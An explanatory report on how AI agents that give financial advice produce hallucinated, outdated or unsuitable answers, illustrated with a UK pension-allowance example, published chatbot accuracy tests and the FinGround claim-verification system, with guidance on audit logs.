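# Detecting and tracing errors by AI agents that give financial advice

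## What hallucinations, advice agents and audit logs are

Banks, brokers and financial advice firms use large language models to answer clients' questions about money, look things up for advisers and draft recommendations. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. An advice agent is a system built around such a model. It looks up data, calls other programs and takes several steps to answer a client or help an adviser.

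A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or its sources do not support it. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, gives a similar definition in *GenAI*, its guidance for 2026. Advice is unsuitable if it does not fit the client's circumstances, needs or tolerance for loss, even if every fact in it is correct. To establish afterwards what happened, a firm needs an audit log, a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, steps, outputs and approvals that others can examine later.

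### A pension question

Suppose that in December 2026 a client of a British advice firm asks the firm's app how much more she can pay into her pension this tax year, which ends on 5 April 2027. The answer depends on the annual allowance, which the UK government's page *Tax on your private pension contributions* defines as the most a person can save in pensions in a tax year before having to pay tax. Employer payments count towards it.

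The allowance is £60,000. Parliament set that figure for 2023-24 and each later year in the *Finance (No. 2) Act 2023*, and LITRG, a UK tax-guidance group, gives the same figure for 2026-27. Professional Pensions' *Budget 26* (2026) reported only minor changes to pensions in the October Budget. The client has paid in £26,000 since April and her employer has added £12,000, a total of £38,000, so she has £22,000 left.

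Some savers may be able to carry forward unused allowance from the previous three years. The allowance can fall for people with high incomes (a threshold income over £200,000 and an adjusted income over £260,000) and for people who have already drawn flexibly on a pension. Tax relief is capped separately at 100% of a person's UK taxable earnings, or £3,600 if that is higher, according to the tax authority's table *Pension schemes rates*. The client in this example has no unused allowance to carry forward, has an income below the thresholds, has not drawn on a pension and earns enough for full tax relief.

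A well-built agent would answer her in four steps:

1. It asks the firm's client database for all contributions since 6 April and gets back the two payments. A request of this kind to another program, together with the result, is a tool call.
2. It searches the firm's library of documents for the rule on the annual allowance and places the page it finds before the model, so that the model answers from that page. This is retrieval.
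3. It adds up the contributions and subtracts them from £60,000, preferably through another tool call, to a calculator.
4. The model writes a reply that gives the client the figure of £22,000.

### Four ways the answer can fail

The agent may retrieve an old rule. The allowance was £40,000 in each of the seven tax years from 2016-17 to 2022-23, and a firm's library may still hold a page from that period. If the search returns that page, the agent subtracts £38,000 from £40,000 and tells the client that she can pay in only £2,000. The reply is a hallucination because it states a false figure as fact, even though every step after the search was correct. It is also grounded, meaning that the documents the system had when it answered support it, so a check that only compares the reply with the retrieved page will pass it. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*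 (Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues) classes such "outdated references" as a type of hallucination in which the model "itself has no issues".

The agent may also misread her file. If it counts her own £26,000 but overlooks her employer's £12,000, it will report £34,000 of unused allowance. This is also a hallucination, and here the system's own data contradict the reply, so checking the reply against its sources can expose the error. If she paid in the full £34,000, the year's contributions would reach £72,000, and she would owe tax on the £12,000 excess at her marginal rate, which would be £4,800 at 40%.

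The agent can still subtract wrongly when both inputs are right, and answer £32,000. Shoeibi and colleagues list miscalculation as a type of hallucination, but it is useful to treat calculation errors separately because they have a different remedy. A calculator would help, whereas better documents would not, and anyone who has the two inputs can redo the subtraction.

Finally, the agent may give the right figure and then recommend that she pay the whole £22,000 into her pension with the firm. Suppose she is 38 and has set that money aside for a deposit on a flat next summer. She normally could not withdraw it before age 57, the minimum from April 2028. The advice is unsuitable but contains no false statement, so a reviewer has to compare it with her plans to find the error. The cause may be that the agent ignored a mention of the flat in her file, or that nobody asked about her plans.

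### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the two main stages of training. During the first stage, pretraining, a model learns which sequences of words are likely. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has not learned a person's birthday may know only what an answer looks like, and it can fill in a date. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

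They also derive a lower bound on such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The proof compares the model's error rate when it writes with its error rate when it is used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. The writing error rate will be at least roughly twice the sorting error rate, provided that the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones and that the model's probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text.

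In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. But they also want the model to score well on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

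They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score an average of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, so it would do better to abstain. A financial firm might well prefer that it abstain, since being told the wrong allowance can harm a client more than being referred to an adviser.

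Training on human feedback may also encourage hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations of hallucination, notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible, because such a system avoids hallucination by declining most questions. The client's question about her allowance is narrow enough for a system of this kind, but a question about what she should do with her savings is too broad.

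Unlike the birthdays, the pension allowance is a widely repeated fact. But it was £40,000 for seven years, so a model that answers from memory may give that outdated figure. Her contributions should not appear in any training text, so without access to her file, a model can only decline to answer or make up a number.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval addresses both gaps by giving the model the current rule and the client's data. A reviewer can also check the answer against this material. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but they caution that it does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

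The answer then depends heavily on the documents in the library. The government's page gives the allowance as £60,000 "this tax year" and does not name the year in that sentence, so a firm's saved copy could go out of date without any visible sign. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend keeping versions of each document, recording the dates when each one applies, and checking that it is current before the model uses it.

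A model can make mistakes even when it has the right text in view. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counted the letters reliably. Better models therefore reduce this kind of error, but they cannot supply facts that nobody has given them, such as the client's plan to buy a flat. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on such hidden context from their analysis.

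### Information, guidance and regulated advice

In the UK, a firm's responsibility for an answer depends partly on whether the answer is information, guidance or regulated advice. Information consists of facts and figures, such as the fact that the client has £22,000 of allowance left. Guidance sets out options and leaves the choice to the client. For example, the agent might explain that she could pay more into her pension or keep the money in savings. Regulated advice recommends a course of action, such as paying the £22,000 into her plan with the firm before April.

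*Advice and guidance*, a page from the Money and Pensions Service, a UK public body, describes guidance as suggesting what a person could do and advice as recommending what they should do. Providers of guidance are responsible for the accuracy of their information but not for what the client decides to do with it. Providers of advice are also liable for the suitability of what they recommend. A false allowance figure is therefore a fault in either case, but the firm is liable for the forgotten flat only once the agent makes a recommendation.

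The line between information and advice can be hard to draw. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sets out its view in the FCA Handbook's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*. Advice requires "an element of opinion", and a key question is whether an impartial observer, considering the context, the timing and everything that passed between the parties, would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice. Telling a customer that an investment is a very good buy, but that the decision is hers, can still be advice. A plain answer to a factual question may remain information, depending partly on whether the firm runs an advisory business and whether it made clear that it was not advising. Because a language model composes its replies as it goes, it could turn a factual answer into a recommendation by adding one sentence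 about the merits of topping up the customer's plan.

Targeted support and limited scope advice are intermediate forms. Targeted support has been available since 6 April 2026, according to Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap*. It allows firms to make suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* gives the example of suggesting a tax-free savings or investment account (an ISA) to people who hold excess cash. Limited scope advice is a personal recommendation based on a restricted set of the client's circumstances. The FCA published final rules on it in *PS26/27* on 2 December 2026, and they take effect in June 2027. Firms that give this advice need not review everything about a client but should consider what is relevant to the advice, according to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope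 and Ongoing Advice*. A plan to buy a house next summer would very likely be relevant to advice about locking away £22,000.

Whether an adviser or a client reads the agent's answer first can also affect when a mistake is caught. With a tool for advisers, the adviser asks the question, reads the draft and decides what to send, so there is human review, a check by a qualified person, before the client sees anything. An adviser who knows the current allowance will probably query an answer of £2,000, and may remember the flat from a meeting. When an agent answers clients directly, the first reader is a client who asked because she did not know the answer, and a later review may find the mistake only after she has acted on it. FINRA reports that brokers have focused their use of generative AI on internal processes and looking up information, most commonly to summarise documents and extract information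 from them.

### What an audit log is for

In the pension case, a useful log would hold entries for each step, and different entries would expose different failures.

| Log entry | Content in the pension case | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Database tool call | Payments of £26,000 and £12,000 | Misread contributions |
| Retrieved document, with its version | Allowance rule for 2026-27 | Old £40,000 limit |
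| Calculation | £60,000 − £38,000 = £22,000 | Wrong subtraction |
| Client's recorded plans | Flat purchase next summer | Unsuitable advice |
| Question, reply and any approval | Exact words, times and the reviewer's name | Recommendation that nobody checked |

Firms use such records for three purposes, each of which requires different contents. One is finding faults. If several clients receive allowances that are £20,000 too low, an engineer can use the retrieval entries to find the outdated page. FINRA suggests that firms may store logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" and track which model version they used and when.

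An audit log can also help prove what the agent said. Suppose a client complains two years later that the agent told her to pay in the money, and the firm replies that it only gave her a figure. The exact wording of the whole exchange matters far more in that dispute than the agent's intermediate steps, because the FCA's test takes account of everything that passed between the parties. The firm also has to show that nobody has altered the record since. A tamper-evident log helps because any later change or deletion leaves a detectable mark.

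Explaining why the agent gave an answer is harder. A log that contains the old page and a correct subtraction fully explains the £2,000. But if the agent overlooked the employer's payment, the log can show that the database returned both payments and the reply used only one, but not what happened inside the model to cause the omission. FINRA warns that agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain.

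## How often chatbots answer money questions wrongly: Saturn's test of 18 models

Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, tried to measure how often public, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot answer money questions wrongly. Saturn's *Artificial Authority*, published in September 2026, reports that the models made mistakes 57% of the time on average. Saturn counted incomplete answers as mistakes, and more than half of the mistakes were omissions.

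### How Saturn graded the answers

Saturn's team put 121 questions to 18 models and asked each question up to five times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. This produced more than 10,000 answers. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Saturn left one retired model out of the headline averages, which cover the other 17.

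An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. In the pension example, a reply of "£22,000" would be correct but would still fail if the marking scheme also required the 5 April deadline or a warning that people with high incomes may have a smaller allowance.

Under a standard like this, scores fall as questions require more items, even if the model is just as accurate on each one. A model with a 90% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, would pass 53% (0.9⁶) of questions that require six items but only 12% (0.9²⁰) of those that require twenty. Saturn's hard questions also involved interacting tax rules and precise figures, whereas the easiest needed no calculation, so the models were probably less accurate on individual items in the hard questions too.

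### Results by difficulty and model

| Models and questions | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 57% |
| All 17, easiest questions | 46% |
| All 17, hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max) (best free model) | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) (best overall, paid) | 39% |
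| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), hard questions | 67% |

An Arabic version of the Financial Times report on the test, *غالبية الاستشارات المالية عبر الذكاء الاصطناعي «خاطئة»* (شبلي, 2026), gives the same figures of 57% overall, 88% for complex questions and 39% for Claude Opus 5. Some models failed 99% of the hardest questions, a figure also reported in Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

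The 57% is an average across models, not weighted by how many people use each one. If every model counts equally, the rates for free and paid models imply that Saturn tested about ten free models and seven paid ones. Testing more paid models would have lowered the average. For people who use only free chatbots, the 63% rate for free models is more relevant.

Error rates differed much more between individual models than the gap of 14 percentage points between free and paid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic makes both. A firm that recorded only "Claude" in its audit log therefore couldn't tell from the log which model had given an answer, which strongly affects how likely the answer was to be wrong. Newer models did better than earlier versions, according to the Financial Times report, so the September averages may well overstate the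 error rates of models released since.

### How many of the failures were false statements

Randall gives a partial breakdown of the failures. The most common type, 37.1% of them, was an answer that was incomplete in a way Saturn's other categories did not cover. Another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and out-of-date regulatory guidance 2.3%. The remaining 36.1% included other kinds of mistake. Other coverage of the test mentions arithmetic errors, missing risk warnings and a failure to account for coming tax changes.

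These shares are easier to interpret as parts of all the answers. Assuming that Saturn gave each failed answer one label, 100 typical answers would divide roughly as follows:

- 43 passed.
- 32 were incomplete.
- 3 or 4 contained an invented rule.
- 1 relied on outdated guidance.
- 21 failed in other ways.

On this reading, between 5 and 25 answers in 100 failed mainly because they stated something false. The range is wide because the last group mixes false statements with missing warnings, and an answer labelled incomplete could also contain a false statement. Even so, 57% is not a hallucination rate, and headlines that simply call the answers "wrong" are misleading on this point.

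Omissions can still do harm. A client who learns that she has £22,000 of allowance left, but not that the tax year ends on 5 April, may pay in too late. A detector that looks for unsupported claims will pass an incomplete answer if everything in it is true. To find the omission, a reviewer needs a list of what the answer should have contained, which Saturn's marking scheme provided.

### Three reported errors

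The most expensive error came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which misstated pension tax rules in a way that could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. That is more than three times the £4,800 tax bill in the pension example, where the agent misread the client's data. Claude Haiku 4.5's error was a hallucination about the rules themselves, so a check against the current rules should expose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the worst of the free models, so its error is a poor guide to how the better ones perform.

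In another case, a Claude model answered that a graduate could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. No such exemption exists, and moving could increase the monthly repayments, according to Begeek's *Conseils financiers* (2026). This is also a hallucination, in which the model made up a rule. Someone who checks the answer may find no document that either supports the exemption or expressly denies it. A checking system therefore has to look for missing support as well as contradictions.

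In the third error, a Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday, an agreed break from repayments, would not affect their credit score. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) and Begeek both report that this was untrue. A careful borrower might have asked about credit scores if the answer had left them out, but the false statement gave the borrower a reason not to ask.

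All three statements were false whoever the customer was, so none is unsuitable advice in the sense used here, and a reviewer could identify them as errors without seeing a client's file. Customers would find them harder to spot because, as Randall notes, the wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones.

### Saturn's interests and the limits of its test

More than 750 advice firms use Saturn's software, so the company gains if people conclude that general chatbots are unsafe for financial questions. Chen points out that it has also been pressing the FCA to regulate financial advice from AI. This doesn't make the figures false, but Saturn chose the questions and the standard for passing, and both choices affect the headline figure. With the same models and marking, the failure rate would have been 46% on a test of only the easiest questions and 88% on a test of only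 hard ones.

Articles that repeat Saturn's figures are not further tests, so Chen overstates the evidence in describing the findings as independently corroborated by more than a dozen other outlets. Corroboration would require someone else to put the questions to the models again, or to write a comparable set and mark the answers.

The number of questions also limits how precisely the test can rank models. Repeating a question five times shows how consistent a model is but adds little information about how the model would do on other questions. For a model that passes 61% of 121 questions, the 95% margin of error is as much as nine percentage points in either direction. A gap of four or five points between two models could therefore be due to chance, though the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far too large for that.

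The main limitation for banks and advice firms is that Saturn tested general chatbots. An advice agent may run on one of the same models, but retrieval and tool calls should reduce the number of outdated figures, invented rules and miscalculations. A firm can also give its agent a list of warnings and deadlines to include for each topic, which might prevent many of the omissions. But an agent can retrieve the wrong page or misread a client's file, and Saturn did not test for either error. The 57% figure gives a firm reason to test its own agent, but it is a poor estimate of what that test would find.

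### What Which? found

The British consumer organisation Which? has run a smaller test with its own questions and marking. Its researchers put 15 common personal finance questions, chosen from search trends, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity and to the AI Overviews in Google's search results. Specialists in each subject marked every answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy. In the podcast interview *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), the data journalist Josh Wilson says the team reinstalled the browser before each question so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. Which? sells money guidance to its members, so it has some interest in the results, but it does not sell AI software to advisers.

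In the Which? test, Gemini scored highest for accuracy, with 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity lowest, with 58%. These scores can't be compared directly with Saturn's average pass rate of 43%, or 37% for free models, because Which? gave partial credit. A chatbot that earned 12 of the 20 accuracy marks on every question would score 60% with Which? but might not pass a single question under Saturn's rule.

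The results of the two tests are more clearly consistent on which kinds of questions chatbots answer well or badly. Which? found that chatbots did better on simple questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth or how equity release (borrowing against or selling part of a home in later life) works. They did worse when the answer depended on the user's circumstances, although most asked sensible follow-up questions. For example, when the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, three of the five chatbots asked for both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools asked only for salary.

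The same types of error appear in both tests. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Several answers about investing left out basics such as the risks and the advice to hold shares for at least five years. Outdated information seems to have been more prominent in the Which? test than in Saturn's, perhaps because Which? asked about things that change quickly, such as the best savings rates.

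Which? also found a problem that does not appear in the coverage of Saturn's test. When the researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. The chatbots appear to have given an American answer. ChatGPT cited American websites for it, so an answer like this can match its sources and still be wrong for the person who asked.

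Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, which a few different questions could have changed considerably, but a weaker reply to the individual errors. Wilson argues that even if only one user in ten or twenty received answers like these, the potential for harm would be enormous because so many people use the tools.

OpenAI replied that its own tests, with search switched on, gave different results from those Which? described. Search can help with current rates and rules, but it can also bring in less reliable sources. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion in an answer about council tax, and Google's AI Overviews linked to a promotional YouTube video in an answer about investing. A firm can avoid this by restricting its agent to documents it has approved, but it then has to keep them up to date.

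Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier Which? test, from September 2025, in which researchers asked six tools how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", deliberately overstating the actual allowance of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot advised on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake. Clients often misremember limits and dates, so a firm's own tests should include questions with false premises.

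### Tests of whether the advice suits the client

Saturn and Which? mainly tested whether answers were accurate and complete, while researchers at King's College London examined whether recommendations suited the investor. They presented the same ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 professional advisers and nine language models, according to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than the advisers did, but these portfolios were only slightly less volatile over the long term. Over 20 years, that caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 in lost returns for every £100,000, although advisers' fees would have consumed much of the difference.

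Other research on general saving and investing is more favourable to the models. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Vereckey, reports that AI advice encourages people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they get older. These findings are compatible with Saturn's, because such broad principles are well known and stable, while Saturn's hard questions depended on exact British tax rules. The article also reports that the advice often fails to adjust properly when someone loses their job. A check of each factual claim could miss this kind of unsuitable advice.

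## Checking each claim against source documents: FinGround

A bank or advice firm that holds the relevant documents can check an agent's answer against them before anyone relies on it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that does this one claim at a time. The system answers questions about the reports that American companies file with their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and rewrites statements the filings do not support. The same method could check a statement about a client's pension against the firm's rules and the client's file, but the researchers tested it only on English-language American filings.

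### From a question to a cited answer

FinGround starts with retrieval, using a small classifier to sort each question by difficulty. For a simple question, the system runs a keyword search for a single passage. For a harder one, it also searches by meaning and looks through tables, and for the hardest, it alternates between searching and reasoning. A table cell containing "500" means nothing without its row and column headings, so FinGround keeps the headings attached when it cuts a filing into pieces. It also labels each piece with its document, section and page. When the researchers tried to cite table cells without this preparation, 23% of the citations pointed to the wrong cells.

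A language model then drafts an answer, and FinGround splits the draft into claims that a reader could check separately. "Revenue rose 4% to $500 million", for example, contains one claim about growth and another about the amount. FinGround labels each claim as one of six types, because different types need different checks.

| Type of claim | Invented example | How FinGround checks it |
|---|---|---|
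| Numerical | Revenue was $500 million | Compares the figure with a table cell |
| Temporal | Sales fell in the third quarter | Extracts and compares the period |
| Entity-attribute | Maria Lopez is the finance director | Matches the name to the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 4% in a year | Redoes the comparison |
| Regulatory | SEC rules require this disclosure | Looks up the rule |
| Computational | Gross margin was 61.3% | Rebuilds the formula and recalculates |

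Next, a second model matches each claim to the passage or table cell relevant to it. For a numerical claim, the system extracts the value, unit, period and company so it can compare all four. The researchers estimate that about 13% of matches are wrong, and these errors affect every later step.

FinGround then labels each claim as supported if the evidence backs it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, or unverifiable if the system finds no relevant evidence. It treats unverifiable claims as failures, so it would probably catch invented rules such as the student loan exemption in Saturn's test.

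Finally, FinGround rewrites the claims that failed. It finds each claim's wording in the draft, searches again if necessary, and writes a replacement that cites a page or table cell. In one example, it corrected Apple's quarterly gross margin from 42.3% to 45.2% and cited the figure's row and column. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer. A firm can set it to delete failed claims instead of repairing them.

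### Recomputing a gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. Suppose a filing shows revenue of $500 million and cost of sales of $310 million for 2025, and an agent tells an adviser that the gross margin was 61.3%. FinGround would check the claim as follows:

1. It finds the formula. The claim mentions gross margin, so the system picks the matching template from its library of 47: revenue minus cost of sales, divided by revenue.
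2. It fetches the operands, the numbers that go into the formula. These are the $500 million and $310 million in the 2025 column.
3. It recomputes the margin: (500 − 310) / 500 = 38.0%.
4. It compares the results. The claimed 61.3% is far outside the tolerance of 0.5%, so the verdict is contradicted.

The agent had divided the gross profit of $190 million by the cost of sales instead of by revenue.

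A check that only matches text would have trouble catching this error. It tests whether a passage supports a sentence, which works for "revenue was $500 million" because the filing prints that figure. But the filing may not print the margin, so neither 61.3% nor 38.0% would appear in it. The check would find a table on the right subject with no conflicting percentage, and it could not determine which figure was correct without doing the arithmetic. Guo and colleagues found that generic checks failed on ratios and margins even when the search had returned the right passage.

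The paper also compares FinGround with FActScore, a general-purpose system that splits answers into facts but treats all facts alike. On 200 computational claims, FActScore caught 57% of the errors and FinGround caught all of them. The two systems differ in several other ways, so recomputation may not explain the whole gap.

The tolerance allows for rounding, but the paper does not specify whether 0.5% means half a percentage point or 0.5% of the figure. A claim of 38.4% would pass under the first reading and fail under the second. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses a tighter rule for a similar check, allowing half a unit in the last digit reported, which is 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal place.

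VeriFin takes its numbers from the machine-readable data that companies file and determines the formula without using the answer it is checking. It abstains if it can't establish both the numbers and the formula. In tests with six models and three sets of questions, it accepted no answer that the researchers knew to be wrong. But when GPT-5.5 answered 67 questions from one set, VeriFin accepted 34 correct answers, rejected six correct ones and abstained on 20.

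Recomputation also depends on fetching the right operands. Suppose the company's margin was 35.0% in 2024 and the agent gives that as the 2025 figure. If the checker also reads the 2024 column, the recalculation will agree and the claim will pass.

Wrong inputs seem to be far more common than arithmetic errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. It attributed 76% to missing, wrong or unsupported source data and 17% to a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Only two answers failed because of arithmetic or a similar accounting slip. Nobody checked the model's labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a firm that only reran its agent's calculations would probably catch few mistakes.

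FinGround should do better than that because it looks up the formula and the operands afresh, but some terms have more than one plausible formula, and a library of templates helps only if it contains the one the question calls for. One agent in the FinVerify study calculated that a division of Caterpillar brought in 19.1% of the company's total revenue. The expected answer was 17.5%, the division's share of revenue from all reportable segments.

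### How well the detector finds hallucinations

Guo and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 questions with answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three financial experts labelled the claims. Of the claims that FinGround flagged, 92.7% were hallucinations (its precision), and it found 90.2% of all the hallucinations (its recall). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 91.4%. A detector that flagged every claim would have perfect recall but low precision, which would lower its F1.

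SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers from the same model, scored 72.8%, and the best other rival system scored 79.1%. FinGround did best on claims about people and companies (95.6%) and worst on plain numbers (88.1%).

The detector is a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o scored 95.0% but cost $0.047 per question, compared with $0.003 for FinGround. The extra four cents would be worth paying for a question about someone's pension.

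All of these models are old by December 2026 standards; the version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024. FinGround's F1 fell to about 88% on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose output was not in its training data, so a firm would need to test the detector again on answers from its own model.

### Fewer hallucinations but few extra correct answers

The researchers then ran the whole system on three public sets of questions about company reports and compared it with GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

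| Question set | Hallucinated claims, GPT-4o | Hallucinated claims, FinGround | Correct answers, GPT-4o | Correct answers, FinGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18.6% | 3.6% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| TAT-QA | 15.2% | 3.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| FinanceBench | 22.4% | 4.9% | 65.2% | 67.9% |

To measure how much of the reduction in hallucinations came from better retrieval, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same documents that FinGround had retrieved for the FinQA questions. GPT-4o's rate of hallucinated claims fell from 18.6% to 11.3%, while the full FinGround system reached 3.6%. Retrieval therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and checking and rewriting for the other half.

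The hallucination rate counts both contradicted and unverifiable claims, so a true statement without evidence counts as a hallucination. This measure favours FinGround, which removes or replaces exactly such statements.

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The paper lists an "unconditional" accuracy of 71.2% for FinGround and 71.9% for GPT-4o, but it does not define the term. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average of its three scores in the table. The same calculation would give FinGround 73.8%, so the two published figures do not seem to measure the same thing. Either way, the systems are within two points of each other. On FinQA, GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval scored 75.8%, slightly higher than the full system's 75.1%.

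These results are compatible because a system can remove an unsupported sentence without finding the right answer. When FinGround deleted claims that failed its checks instead of rewriting them, its hallucination rates stayed the same, but its accuracy on FinQA fell to 70.2%. A firm that adopted such a system should expect its agent to make fewer false statements, but not to answer many more questions correctly.

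### How small error rates add up

FinGround left an average of 4.1% of claims hallucinated across the three sets. But an answer to a client or adviser may contain many claims, which makes an error somewhere in it more likely. If each of *n* claims has probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten claims at 4.1%, this is 1 − 0.959¹⁰, or about 34%.

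Errors may not be independent, since one wrong document can cause several bad claims in the same answer. With ten claims per answer, a rate of 4.1% means an average of 0.41 bad claims per answer. The share of answers with at least one bad claim could be as low as 4.1%, if every claim in the affected answers were wrong, or as high as 41%, if no answer had more than one.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four agents wrote 1,440 research memos about 30 companies, averaging 48 to 63 claims per memo, depending on the agent. Company documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

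With independent errors, the formula would have predicted 43% to 68%. The gap was widest for the agent that used GPT-5.5, whose faulty memos contained an average of three contradicted claims. Similar clustering would make the 34% estimate for FinGround too high, though errors would probably still not be rare.

Luo and colleagues did not count claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted, so their rates are not directly comparable with FinGround's. People confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they reviewed. The paper audited claims the checker had verified but leaves the results blank, so it is unclear how many errors the checker missed.

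### Errors in rewritten claims and near misses

Rewriting can also add errors. Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten claims and found that FinGround had introduced an error in 4.1% of them. In one case, FinGround changed the stated improvement in a company's operating margin from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. The new figure is much closer, but a reader may be less inclined to question it because it comes with a citation. An audit log should therefore keep both the original claim and its replacement.

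These errors also accumulate. When FinGround rewrote three or more claims in an answer, 14.3% of the answers contained a new error. Rewriting the whole answer reduced this to 8.6%, but the researchers had only about 30 such answers, so the difference may be due to chance.

The detector is weaker on figures that are nearly right. Its recall fell to 71.4% on 50 claims with false values within 5% of the true ones. In the pension example, an answer of £23,000 instead of £22,000 would fall within this range, and acting on it would cost the client £400 in tax at 40%. Guo and colleagues recommend that people check every numerical claim when small errors have material consequences, which would include most answers about tax limits.

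### The trial with analysts

For four weeks, 24 analysts at one financial firm used FinGround for 1,847 queries about 43 filings. They strongly preferred citations to table cells over citations to paragraphs, because they could verify a figure in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued explanations of how an answer conflicted with its source, such as that the source gave $4.2 billion and the answer $4.8 billion. Twenty of the 24 rated the system at least four out of five for practical acceptability.

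The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that FinGround had missed. That is 1.5% of the queries, but the paper gives a miss rate of 3.8% without stating the denominator. The count includes only misses that an analyst noticed. Guo and colleagues warn that analysts who come to trust the system may check less. Reported misses could then fall while actual misses stayed the same.

About 15 of the 27 involved calculations for which the search had not retrieved the necessary figures. FinGround caught every computational error in the test of 200 claims, so the trial suggests that retrieval may be the weaker part of the method in daily use.

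### Correct figures with the wrong meaning

Newer models rarely miscopy numbers. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on company filings. For those two, about 99% of the checkable figures matched the source in digits and arithmetic. In most of their remaining errors, the model copied or calculated a number correctly but presented it as something it was not.

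For example, the researchers asked how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in the filing, but it covered only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it gave the £26,000 that the pension client paid in as the total paid in by everyone.

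A check that only looks for the number in the source would pass both answers. FinGround also compares the company, period and unit, so it should catch some of these errors. But it has to identify that the question was about the group or the total, and the cell it cites may not make that clear. An adviser who follows the citation will find the same number as in the answer, so they also have to read the headings and notes around it.

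### Outdated documents

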